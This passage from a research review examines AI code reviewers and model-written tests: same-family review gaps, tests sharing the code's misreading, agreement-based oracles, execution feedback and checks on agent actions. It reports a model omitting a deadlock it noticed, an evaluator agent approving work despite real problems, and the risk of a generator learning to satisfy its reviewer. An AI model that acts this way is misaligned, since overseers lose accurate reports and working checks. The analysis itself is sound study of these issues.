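Summaries of the model's reasoning showed that it often noticed a bug but left it out of the review. In one pull request, it recognised that a function could deadlock, with two processes each waiting forever for a lock held by the other. It spent about a fifth of its reasoning on the deadlock but reported only a less serious bug. When instructed to be thorough, it reported both. Caridad attributes the omissions partly to Codex's built-in review prompt, which favours a short list of problems that the author would want to fix.

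With different instructions, GPT-5.5 reported some of the bugs it had not reported before. Recall therefore depends on both how readily a reviewer reports bugs and how well it detects them.

The extra instruction would leave the pairing gap unchanged only if it raised GPT-5.5's recall equally on both sets of code. Caridad gives no figures for the original instructions, so whether it did so is unknown. A developer who runs Codex's review command as supplied may get worse reviews of Claude's code than from Opus.

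The post also reports no false alarm rate. The pull requests had about 1.5 verified bugs each, so most comments in a review of seven to ten could not have matched a verified bug, although some might have described real bugs missing from the answer key. In Song's experiment with planted errors, Claude came first on code because of its precision, which Caridad's comparison leaves out.

### The answer key and Greptile's product

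Caridad built the answer key from the sentiment of replies to comments, the balance of upvotes and downvotes, and the later history of the code. These are reasonable clues, but developers may approve a convincing comment that is wrong or ignore a correct one. Bugs that nobody commented on would also be hard to find this way.

Greptile's own reviewer usually runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. If it wrote many of the comments, the answer key would over-represent bugs that those models find easily. This could affect the pairing gap if Claude had reviewed more of one set and GPT more of the other, but not if the same mix of models had reviewed both. The post does not identify the models that wrote the comments.

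Greptile also has a commercial interest in the result. The post introduces Model Inversion, a feature that sends Claude's pull requests to GPT and GPT's to Claude. A day later, Greptile listed the feature as experimental in its changelog and cited this research as its basis. The result needs an independent replication that publishes its bug list and each reviewer's false alarms.

### More comments on a product's own code

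Selvanayagam and Ghaleb provide a different kind of evidence, which at first appears to contradict Caridad. They counted how many comments each of four products left on public GitHub pull requests it had written and on those other products had written. The last column gives Cliff's delta, which measures how far two sets of counts differ. It is the probability that a random pull request from the first group has more comments than a random one from the second, minus the probability that it has fewer.

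| Reviewing product | Comments per pull request by other products | Comments per pull request of its own | Size of Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 | 0.15 |
| Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 | 0.14 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 | 0.27 |

Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q averaged 58–65% more comments on their own pull requests. The two groups overlapped heavily (the values of delta were small), and a minority of pull requests with very many comments produced most of the difference in the averages.

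A reviewer that leaves more comments has not necessarily found more bugs. Opus's reviews in Caridad's tests contained praise, style suggestions and warnings about problems that might never arise. The GitHub data do not include a list of real defects, so nobody can calculate recall or precision from them.

The pull requests also differ in more than authorship. The same outside reviewer, CodeRabbit, labelled 49.0% of its comments on Copilot's code as potential issues, compared with 29.9% of its comments on Codex's. The difference could come from the kinds of changes the two agents make or from the projects that use them.

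The rows for Copilot and Codex are close to a two-by-two comparison, because Codex wrote about 86% of the pull requests from other products that Copilot reviewed, and Copilot wrote about 87% of those that Codex reviewed. If Copilot commented more on its own pull requests only because they draw more comments from every reviewer, Codex should also have commented more on them than on its own. It did so by only 0.02 comments on average, so something else must have contributed to Copilot's higher count. But the two products reviewed different pull requests, and a product's review of its own work may start under different conditions. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb therefore do not treat the difference as an effect of authorship. They propose an experiment in which reviewers from the same model, a related model and an unrelated model review pull requests with known defects.

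### Eight models on one team's code

When the two reviewers report different bugs, a team may gain more from using both than from choosing between them. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) examined how much reviewers' findings differed in a software team's own records. Between April and June 2026, two to four models separately reviewed each of 18 items, mostly code changes. Each model wrote a review, then criticised and revised it. A person compared the results and confirmed 154 defects.

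| Reviewer | Defects in the items it reviewed | Recall | 95% interval | Defects no other model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 | 64.3% | 46–79% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 61.1% | 45–75% | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 111 | 59.5% | 50–68% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 58.1% | 43–72% | 15 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 88 | 51.1% | 41–61% | 9 |
| Kimi k2.6 | 100 | 47.0% | 38–57% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64 | 46.9% | 35–59% | 6 |
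| Gemini 3.1 | 39 | 15.4% | 7–30% | 4 |

Gemini was clearly the weakest. The other intervals overlap, and the models reviewed different items, so the order of the remaining rows means little. The recall figures are probably too high for every model, because the list of confirmed defects consists almost entirely of what the models found.

Of the 154 defects, 87 (56.5%) were found by only one model. In the items that both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 reviewed, they found 48 defects between them, 17 of which appeared in both reviews. Each model therefore found an average of 32.5 defects, and adding the second model's review increased the total by nearly half. This does not count the extra false findings someone would have had to check.

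Stone also estimates how the share of defects found grows as more companies' models take part. One company's models find 33.6% of the defects on average, two companies' models find 57.1%, and all five find 100%. The 100% is true almost by definition, since the list of defects came from the models' findings. The earlier figures exaggerate the gain, because Stone counts a defect as missed by a company even if none of its models reviewed the item. Gemini found 6 of the 39 defects in the items it reviewed, but Stone counts this as 6 of 154. If we count only the items that each company's models reviewed, one company's models find about 45% of the defects on average. Some of the rise from one company to two therefore comes from reviewing more items.

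Stone recommends reviews by models from different companies over repeated reviews by one model, but Stone's data cannot support that preference because no model reviewed the same unchanged code twice. A model can list different bugs when it reviews the same code again. In Song's experiment, two fresh reviews by Claude overlapped only slightly more than a review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4. The overlap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in Stone's records was smaller, at 35%, but the two studies used different code and scoring.

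Opus wrote some of the team's code, and a fresh Opus session reviewed it alongside models from other companies. On two items, Opus missed defects that other models caught. Elsewhere, Opus caught what Stone considers the most consequential defects that the other reviewers missed. These cases are too few to measure a pairing effect, and a Claude model helped to draft the answer keys, which may have favoured Opus. Still, only Opus found six of the confirmed defects in its own family's code.

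## Tests written by the model that wrote the code

A coding agent often decides the expected results in the tests for its own program. Those tests may therefore have the same problem as a lenient reviewer, even though the program either produces the expected result or doesn't.

Suppose a shop wants a function that accepts a coupon "from $25, for three or more items". (The rule comes from an example that Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, use for a different purpose.) The model reads "from $25" as "over $25" and writes this function and test:

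```python
def coupon_valid(subtotal, count):
    return subtotal > 25 and count >= 3

def test_coupon_valid():
    assert coupon_valid(40, 3)
    assert not coupon_valid(10, 5)
    assert not coupon_valid(25, 5)   # exactly $25 is too little
```

Each `assert` line fails the test if its condition is false, and here all three conditions are true. The last line uses the one subtotal that exposes the bug, but its expected value is based on the same misreading as the function. If another programmer later corrected the function, the test would fail and make the correction look wrong.

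A test *triggers* a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. It *detects* the fault if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. The last line above triggers the fault without detecting it.

### Seeing the code first

*On the risk of coding before testing* measured how often models detect their own faults by writing tests. Five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote ten solutions to each task in three Python benchmarks. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. The model that had written the program then wrote tests for it.

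In the *agentic workflow*, the conversation showed the faulty program as the model's reply to a request, and the user then asked for tests. In the *test-driven workflow*, the model wrote tests in a new conversation that contained only the task description. The tests detected about 14% of the faults in the agentic workflow and 25% in the test-driven workflow.

The researchers also tried new conversations that included the code, with and without prompts that asked for more thought. With *chain-of-thought* prompting, the model reasoned about the expected behaviour before it wrote the tests. With *chain-of-verification*, it wrote tests, answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them, and revised them. In a third variant, it summarised the code in words first. The table shows how many percentage points lower each arrangement scored than tests written from the description alone.

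| Model | Same conversation | New conversation with code | Chain of thought | Chain of verification | Summary first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.8 | 15.2 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17.7 | 18.2 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.6 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 12.8 |
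| Average | 12.7 | 13.2 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 15.5 |

(The paper gives averages of 11.7 for the first column and 13.4 for the third, so each of those columns probably contains a misprint.)

Starting a new conversation made almost no difference if it included the code. By contrast, Khullar and colleagues found that models' leniency when rating patches largely disappeared in a new conversation. Here the problem seems to be the code itself, which the model treats as evidence of what the program should do. Once the models could see the code, they made little use of the description. Removing it lowered scores by another 1.9 points on average, and the drop was not significant for any model.

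None of the three prompting methods clearly reduced the loss, and neither did built-in reasoning. GPT-5 mini, which reasoned before answering, and DeepSeek, which did not, both lost about 14 points in the agentic workflow. Even when the researchers made the MBPP task descriptions vaguer in three different ways, tests written from them detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written with the code in view.

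A developer can apply this fairly easily by asking for the tests before the program, or in a separate conversation that leaves the program out. Tests written this way still missed three quarters of the faults in the study, although these were the hardest available and the detection rate would be higher for ordinary bugs. Each model tested only its own programs, so the study doesn't show whether a different model would do better.

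### Right input, wrong answer

Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, yet they often triggered the fewest. The models that had seen the code therefore seem to have written tests that reached the faults but expected the wrong results, although the researchers did not examine the expected results directly. Neither the number of tests nor their coverage explains the difference well. Claude Haiku wrote 4,374 tests from descriptions alone and 7,789 with chain-of-verification, which detected fewer faults. Nearly all the sets of tests ran more than 95% of the lines when the model had the description. A set of tests can therefore have high coverage and pass in full while treating a bug as correct behaviour.

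The gap was wider in a larger study by some of the same researchers, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026). They collected 73,785 faulty programs from the same five models, discarded the 43,272 that were easy to expose, and kept the hardest fault for each task and model, 6,066 in all. Models then wrote tests, and the researchers drew sets of them that matched the full pool on one of three measures: lines run, branches taken, or small artificial bugs exposed (*mutation testing*). On average, these sets triggered 32% to 39% of the faults, depending on the measure, but detected 1% to 2%.

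Hamidi and colleagues then tried to repair the oracles. They took tests that triggered a fault, removed the expected results, and asked a model to supply new ones from the task description, with the faulty program hidden. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the corrected tests caught about 8% of the faults on average. In the best combination, detection rose from 1.0% to 28.6%, but the original tests had triggered 77% of the faults. The model therefore often failed to give the right output even when it had a suitable input and the description.

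These averages cover only the sets chosen by mutation testing. In the sets chosen by the other two measures, detection was the same before and after the correction in every row. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the correction changing only the expected results, not the inputs. But that was also true of the mutation sets, and detection depends on the expected results. Perhaps the corrected tests never entered the other sets. Some of the remaining failures may also come from ambiguous descriptions, as may some of the false rejections in Jin and Chen's experiment.

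Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, had models solve programming contest problems from the site AtCoder, then ran each model's solutions on two kinds of test made with that model. When the model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its solutions passed up to 40% more often than on the official tests. When the model supplied random inputs and the expected outputs came from a correct solution, the gap was at most 5%. The paper reports these gaps as percentages, but they are probably percentage points, since they compare two pass rates.

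If 40 of 100 solutions are correct and 80 pass the model's own tests, a 40-point gap, then at least 40 of the 60 wrong solutions have passed. The difference between the 40-point and 5-point gaps suggests that wrong expected outputs caused most of the larger gap, although the inputs also differed. The models could pass their own tests on hard problems where they failed the official tests entirely.

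Still, some solutions failed tests written by the same model, so the tests caught some errors. A model that runs its own tests can find crashes and places where the code doesn't match its understanding of the problem. Having the model check the tests as well is less promising. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to judge test cases the models had written, most of the mistakes were approving incorrect test cases.

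### Errors that cluster

A set of tests can miss a bug if none of the inputs trigger it, even when the expected results are correct. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, compared errors made by models with errors made by people. In a two-dimensional plot of error patterns, the models' errors clustered tightly, while the human errors were scattered. Tests built mainly from model-generated material missed a larger share of human bugs than of model bugs.

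The comparison overstates how well a model's tests catch its own errors, because it includes only errors that somebody has found, and LiveCodeBench's tests were themselves largely model-generated. When Ma and colleagues took model solutions that had passed those tests and submitted them to LeetCode's own judging system, it rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. Because errors cluster, one well-chosen input may expose many similar bugs, but the tests will miss them all if the model never generates that input.

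*Coding Triangle*, which comes from largely the same team, also reports that models' wrong solutions resemble one another, especially when they come from the same model. Most pairs had a similarity score above 0.8 out of 1. This is weak evidence of shared errors because the score counts shared passes as well as shared failures. Two programs that each fail a different 5 of 100 tests would score 0.8. It is more informative that pairs of human-written solutions scored lower.

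Adding more tests of the same kind brings diminishing returns. Suppose each test exposes a wrong program with probability $p$, and the successes of different tests have an average correlation of $\rho$. Ma and colleagues approximate the chance that at least one of $n$ tests exposes it by

$$1-(1-p)^{\,n/(1+(n-1)\rho)}$$

With $p = 0.1$, 50 independent tests would expose the program 99% of the time. If the tests have a correlation of 0.1, this falls to 59%, and adding more tests cannot raise it above 65%. That limit assumes that new tests are as correlated with the old ones as the old ones are with each other, so tests with inputs from a different source could exceed it.

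The experiments showed the same levelling off. On AtCoder problems, 100 tests with random inputs and correct outputs exposed 83% of wrong human solutions, but they exposed every known wrong solution on only 22% of the problems. When the model could study correct and incorrect human solutions before writing the inputs, 50 tests raised these figures to 94% and 41%. When the models wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, their tests often exposed fewer than 60% of the wrong solutions. Many of those tests were invalid and were removed before the count.

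Tests from several models can also help. Zhang and colleagues merged DeepSeek-V3's test inputs with those of other models and found that the merged sets exposed every wrong human solution on more problems. But the merged sets were also larger. And because a correct solution supplied the expected outputs, the result doesn't show whether a second model would write better ones.

### Agreement between programs as an oracle

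A model that can't reliably state a test's expected output can instead write several programs and compare their outputs. Dong and colleagues ask a model for ten simple brute-force solutions to the problem, because slow solutions are often easier to get right. They run all ten on random inputs and estimate each program's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key. If the best program's estimated reliability is at least 0.95, they use its outputs as the expected results for testing the real solution. Otherwise they use only the tests that come with the problem.

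The estimate comes from the *Dawid–Skene model*, a method from 1979 for combining the judgements of several people when nobody knows the right answers. Here the programs take the place of the people. For each input $i$, program $j$ gets a label $U_{ij}$ of 1 if it gave the most common output and 0 if it gave another. Each input also has a hidden state $q$, which is 1 if the majority behaved correctly and 0 if the dissenters did. Let $p_q$ be the share of inputs in state $q$, and $\pi^{(j)}_{qa}$ the probability that program $j$ gets label $a$ in that state. The probability of the labels on input $i$ is then

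$$P(U_i) = \sum_{q\in\{0,1\}} p_q \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{q\,U_{ij}}$$

The product relies on the key assumption that the programs err independently once the hidden state is fixed. An algorithm alternates between estimating the hidden states and estimating the error rates until both converge. A program's reliability is $p_1\pi^{(j)}_{11} + p_0\pi^{(j)}_{00}$, the probability that it is on the correct side.

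Dong and colleagues use seven programs for the coupon rule to illustrate the advantage over voting. Programs A, B and C are correct, but D and E require more than $25, and F and G require more than three items.

| Order | A, B, C | D, E | F, G | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25, five items | Valid | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| $40, three items | Valid | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| $25, three items | Valid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

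All three orders qualify, so the majority is wrong about the last one. If the majority were always right, every program would have made one error. The labels are about 370 times as probable if the majority is wrong about the last order, in which case A, B and C made no errors. The Dawid–Skene model therefore selects this second explanation, with a reliability of 1 for A, B and C and 1/3 for each of the other programs.

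The same reasoning fails when programs share a bug. Suppose A to E are correct, F and G both require more than $25, and the programs process ten qualifying orders, two of them for exactly $25. F and G differ from the other programs only on those two orders, so a simple vote gets all ten right. But if F and G erred independently, they would be unlikely to err on the same two orders. The labels are about 150 times as probable if F and G were right and the majority was wrong, so the model gives the two buggy programs a reliability of 1 and the five correct ones 0.8. If all seven programs treat "from $25" as "more than $25", they agree on every order, all get a reliability of 1, and the tests enforce the error.

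The method did much better than this example suggests when Dong and colleagues tested it on 182 contest problems. With GPT-5.2, ExeCRE wrongly flagged correct solutions on 14 problems on average, compared with 113 for a self-correction method based on the model's own feedback. The final share of correct solutions rose less, from 69.9% to 72.8%. Of the programs ExeCRE adopted as references, 88.5% were correct with GPT-5.2 but only 50.1% with Llama 3.1 8B. Simply asking the model whether a program was right did surprisingly well by this measure. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 94% of the programs it approved were correct, compared with 87% for ExeCRE, but it approved far fewer of the correct programs than ExeCRE did.

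Dong and colleagues also checked whether shared bugs misled the method. They took 233 cases with at least one correct and one wrong program, and grouped the wrong programs that gave identical outputs. When all the wrong programs fell into one group, the method adopted a wrong reference 10.2% of the time, and this rate showed no clear trend as the number of groups grew. However, the one-group cases had only 1.9 wrong programs on average, so some had a single wrong program and therefore no shared bug. The check also left out cases where all ten programs were wrong, which is where a misreading common to all ten would appear.

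## Reviewers that run the program

Running a program shows what it does on a given input. A reviewer that only reads the code has to predict this and can get it wrong. GPT-4, for example, reasoned that a faulty bracket-checking function would accept "()", but running the function on that input would have returned False. Running a program does not show whether its output is right, however, so it would not have corrected GPT-3.5's wrong expected result for the PHP function that adds up cubes.

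A reviewer that can run code still has to choose inputs that expose bugs and know the correct result for each. In many experiments, the researchers supply both in the form of tests. These experiments measure how much a model gains from good tests, which is more than it gains from being able to run code, because the model may repeat its bug when it writes the expected results itself.

### Debugging with and without test results

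In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models repair their own programs. The model wrote a program and explained it line by line, and the program was then judged correct or incorrect. If it was incorrect, the model tried again, up to ten times, though most successful repairs took three rounds or fewer.

The researchers ran this loop with and without test results on two tasks. In one, the model translated 560 C++ functions into Python and saw all ten tests for each. In the other, it wrote the short Python functions of the MBPP benchmark and saw one test out of three. The table gives the share of programs that were correct. (Codex here is an early OpenAI model, not the later coding agent of the same name.)

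| Task | Model | First attempt | After review without running the code | After review with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Codex | 80.4% | 83.9% | 92.5% |
| Translation | GPT-3.5 | 89.1% | 89.1% | 92.7% |
| Translation | GPT-4 | 77.3% | 78.0% | 90.4% |
| MBPP | Codex | 61.4% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| MBPP | GPT-3.5 | 67.6% | 68.2% | 74.2% |
| MBPP | GPT-4 | 72.8% | 76.0% | 80.4% |

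GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were too confident in their first answers when they had no test results, and they made almost no improvements on the translation task. GPT-4 gained 13 points when it was given test results.

The translation figures overstate the method's benefit because the model saw the same tests that were used to select programs for revision and to judge the results. The answer key similarly inflated the results in the experiments that Huang and colleagues re-examined. MBPP gives a fairer measure because the model saw only one of the three tests. On MBPP, the models gained 6.6 to 8.4 points with test results and 0.6 to 3.2 points without them.

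The models benefited both from learning that a program was wrong and from learning how it was wrong. On the translation task, GPT-4 reached 80.9% accuracy when told only that its program had failed, and 88.8% when also given the test results. For Codex, most of the gain came from being told that the program had failed, which raised accuracy to 89.3%. The details added only another 2.3 points.

In a third task, the models wrote database queries for Spider, a benchmark that provides no tests to check them against. The system ran each query and showed the model the first two rows of the result, and the model judged whether the query answered the question. Codex improved from 81.3% to 84.1%, GPT-3.5 from 71.1% to 72.2%, and GPT-4 from 73.2% to 73.6%. Gains this small are what one would expect if the models could see the output but not determine whether it was correct, though database queries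 differ from Python functions in other ways too.

### Repair compared with starting again

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing programs with writing fresh ones. They gave the system a full set of tests for each problem. The model wrote $n$ programs, and if none passed, it explained each failure and attempted $r$ repairs of each program. This produces up to $n + nr$ programs, so to make the comparison fair, they compared repair with that many fresh attempts.

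GPT-4 wrote ten programs for each of 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges, and repaired each program once. Its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh attempts. When it instead wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh attempts. Varied first attempts helped more than repeated repairs of a few programs, probably because a larger set was more likely to include a program that was nearly right.

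These gains are small considering that the tests had already detected every error the system needed to fix. The model still had to diagnose the errors, since an error message may give an input and a wrong output without explaining the cause. To see whether diagnosis was the weak point, Olausson and colleagues had a stronger model write the explanations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained Code Llama's failures, and GPT-4 explained those of GPT-3.5. In every case, repair with the stronger model's explanations beat both self-repair and fresh attempts. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 belong to the same family, so the improvement did not require a model from another family. The stronger model's greater ability is enough to explain it, and the experiment did not include an equally able model from another family for comparison.

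People explained faults better still. Sixteen participants explained the faults in 40 programs by GPT-4, with two explanations for each program. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6% of the time when it worked from these explanations and 33.3% when it worked from its own. On the hardest problems, the figures were 14.7% and 3.7%. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. Doubt appeared in seven of the human explanations and none of GPT-4's.

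The exact ratios come from 2023 models, and developers have since begun to train models on this kind of feedback. In 2025, for example, Gehring and colleagues published RLEF, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to revise its programs in response to failed tests. Fresh attempts are still the right comparison when a developer reports that self-repair works.

### Predicting what a program will do

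Running code can be slow, and it requires the right software and a protected environment. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the result instead. They ran millions of Python functions, recorded how the variables changed line by line, and had another model turn the records into plain-language accounts. They trained the models on these accounts, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for predicting a program's exact output and for solving contest problems.

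The largest model was CWM, an openly available code model from Meta. After this training, its accuracy at predicting the output of its own programs rose from 57.7% to 80.2% on problems from CodeContests and from 68.6% to 86.5% on problems from LiveCodeBench. A version trained only on prediction was correct about 86.1% of the time on programs by Qwen3-32B, so the skill was not noticeably weaker on the model's own code. The models made their predictions in a separate prompt that withheld the expected output. This matters because Gu and colleagues had found that models tend to predict what a correct program would return.

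The model could then work in a loop. It wrote a solution, predicted its output on each example in the problem statement, compared the predictions with the expected outputs, and either submitted the program or revised it. Hidden tests determined whether the submission was correct.

| Training and feedback | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to solve problems, no feedback | 60.8% | 61.0% |
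| Trained to solve and predict, predicted outputs | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Trained to solve and predict, real outputs | 65.3% | 63.8% |

Predicted outputs helped about half as much as real ones. The models in the first two rows were also trained differently, so comparing those rows hides part of the gain from revision. On CodeContests, 57.8% of first attempts by the model that learned to predict were correct, three points lower than for the model that learned only to solve. Revision then fixed 10.4% of the programs and broke 5.0%, for a net gain of 5.4 points. Learning to predict seems to have made the model somewhat worse at solving, but revision more than made up for it.

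The same loop lowered the scores of an ordinary model, Qwen3-32B, by 10.6 points on CodeContests and 20.1 on LiveCodeBench, because the model often predicted the outputs wrongly and ignored the feedback. Asking an existing model to simulate code is therefore a poor substitute for running it. Even the trained models had trouble with calculations such as multiplying large numbers. Maimon and colleagues tested them only on contest problems that fit in a single file.

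Their figures also show that the errors found by running a program depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Qwen3-32B solved 44.7% of the CodeContests problems, and 56.3% of its programs passed the examples in the problem statement. About four in five of its wrong programs therefore failed on an example the model had been given, and running the examples would have caught them. After CWM had revised its programs using real outputs, 86.1% passed the examples but only 65.3% were correct. At least 20 of every 100 submissions passed every example and were still wrong, some perhaps because they ran too slowly. The examples catch many errors in a first attempt, but other tests are needed to find the errors that remain in a program already revised to pass them.

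### An evaluator that uses the application

A reviewer can test a web application by using it as a user would. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), an engineering report from Anthropic, describes three Claude agents that build applications together. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application with Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser. The evaluator also checks the server's responses and the database's contents.

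In the first version, the generator and evaluator agreed on a list of testable behaviours before the generator wrote each part. The list for the level editor of a game-making program had 27 items. Agreeing on the list first puts the tests before the code, an order that helped in the experiments on model-written tests. But the planner, also Claude, wrote the specification from a single sentence, so any misreading of the user would enter both the application and the list.

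The evaluator was a poor tester at first. It found real problems, dismissed them as minor and approved the work, as GPT-4 had done with the function that ignored capital consonants. It also tried only the obvious actions and missed subtler bugs. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt. The report says that separating the evaluator from the generator did not by itself remove the leniency, but that it was much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. The report gives no detection rates to support this.

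The main comparison is between one run by a single agent and one run by all three agents, both using Claude Opus 4.5 and the same request for a game maker. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls, while the game in the other version was playable. But the second run cost more than 20 times as much and had a planner and a far more detailed specification. There was also only one run of each, and the report's author judged the results, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

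When the agents later built a music program with Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator found features that looked finished on the screen but did not work. It reported that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound, and that users could not drag clips along the timeline. The evaluator could play the music but was of little use for judging it, because Claude cannot hear. With the newer model, the evaluator also became an unnecessary expense on work that the generator already did reliably.

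### Codex reviewing code by Codex

OpenAI has published more figures on a case of self-review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that can search the whole repository and run code. The same underlying model, trained for both tasks, serves as Codex's generator and its reviewer.

In a human evaluation on recent changes to popular open-source projects, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had repository access and could run code than when it saw only the change. Special training for review improved the results further. The evaluation added repository access and execution together, so it does not show how much execution contributed. In a talk of the same title, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that repository context alone gave a significant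 advantage over seeing just the change. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from reading more of the repository.

OpenAI chose to accept lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. The reviewer should post a comment only if its expected value is positive:

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another fifteen. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves 17.5 minutes on average (30 − 5 − 7.5), while one with a 20% chance loses five minutes.

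In deployment, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests by people. OpenAI interprets this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on code by its own model. The figures do not quite establish that, because a developer may change code in response to a mistaken comment, and the share of comments that lead to changes doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

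A second experiment, by Trębacz and colleagues, did measure missed bugs. They gave GPT-5.1-Codex the whole repository and an interpreter, and had it review OpenAI's own code containing problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. At every amount of reasoning they tested, it found a smaller share of the known problems in code that Codex itself had written than in code written by people. The share it found in Codex's code also fell faster as the reasoning was reduced.

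Codex's bugs may be harder for any reviewer to find, and the experiment had no reviewer from another family, so this result is not yet evidence that Codex is especially weak at reviewing its own code. A two-by-two comparison like Caridad's, with both reviewers able to run the code, would help settle the question. Kwon's single trial doesn't help because it changed the reviewer's family and its ability to run code at the same time.

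Trębacz and colleagues also watch for the risk that a generator trained on a reviewer's verdicts may learn to write code that the reviewer approves, whether or not the code is correct. They use different reviewers for training and for developers, partly for this reason, and admit that they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

### Reviewing without a specification

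Zietsman argues that the choice of reviewer matters less than whether the reviewer has a specification that a computer can run. Without one, a model from another family only adds a second opinion about the same text. He proposes writing examples of the required behaviour first, running them automatically, and keeping AI review for what examples cannot express, such as the structure of the code. For the function in the opening section, one example would be that the list 4, 7, 7, 9 must give 4, 9. The faulty function fails this example every time, however the reviewer interprets the request.

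His experiments show that the argument is overstated. They used three sets of five functions, with one bug planted in each function, and every reviewer read every function five times without a specification.

| Type of bug | Reviewer | Reviews that found the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook mistakes | Claude | 25 of 25 |
| Breaches of industry conventions | Claude | 19 of 25 |
| Breaches of more obscure conventions | Claude | 15 of 25 |
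| Breaches of more obscure conventions | Codex | 15 of 25 |
| Breaches of more obscure conventions | Gemini | 20 of 25 |
| Breaches of more obscure conventions | Amazon Q | 7 of 25 |

Altogether, plain reading found the bug in 101 of 150 reviews, although Zietsman had chosen the later sets to be difficult. The textbook mistakes included a loop that ended at the wrong point and a leap-year rule that mishandled centuries. A reviewer can know how leap years work without a specification, so the review is circular only where such general knowledge is missing or contains the same mistake as the code.

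Small clues in the code can also substitute for a specification. In the first attempt at the second set, the comments at the top of the functions stated the industry rule, so Claude could compare the code with the comment. Zietsman had to remove those statements and start again. In the third set, one function about the hours of a gas-trading day imported a tool for calculating time differences but never used it. Amazon Q found the bug in all five reviews with that line and in two of five without it.

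The accident with the comments suggests that a rule can help a reviewer even when nobody can run it. Writing down the rule supplies knowledge the reviewer may lack. Running it as a test also gives a fixed verdict that does not depend on how a model reads. Jin and Chen's reviewers had the rule in prose but still rejected many correct programs, which a sound test would have passed.

The executable examples caught all 15 bugs, but Zietsman points out that this was close to guaranteed, because the examples' writer knew where each bug was. Someone writing examples for real software would not know, and might leave out the case that exposes a bug. The experiments also included no correct functions, so they could not measure false alarms. His proposal is still sensible for rules that a business knows and a model may not, such as an unpublished discount policy, though a person who knows the policy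 has to supply it.

### More models or more evidence

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, directly tested the distinction between another reader and another source of information. They tested it on actions by AI agents, such as deleting files or changing the structure of a database. In one case, an agent needs approval to change a database. Someone has withdrawn the approval, but the copy of the records that the agent reads still shows it.

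Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, checked the proposed actions. Every proposal went through two checks and needed both to approve. The first was always by Qwen and used data from the same source as the agent's. The researchers varied the model and the source for the second check. These are the shares of 849 unsafe proposals that passed both:

| Second check | Same source | Independent source |
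|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Other model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the model reduced unsafe approvals by about 11 points, and changing the source reduced them by about 41. The benefits added up, with no sign that either change made the other more useful. This fits evidence on judges in general. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), for example, found that the votes of ten models carried only as much information as the votes of 3.51 independent judges.

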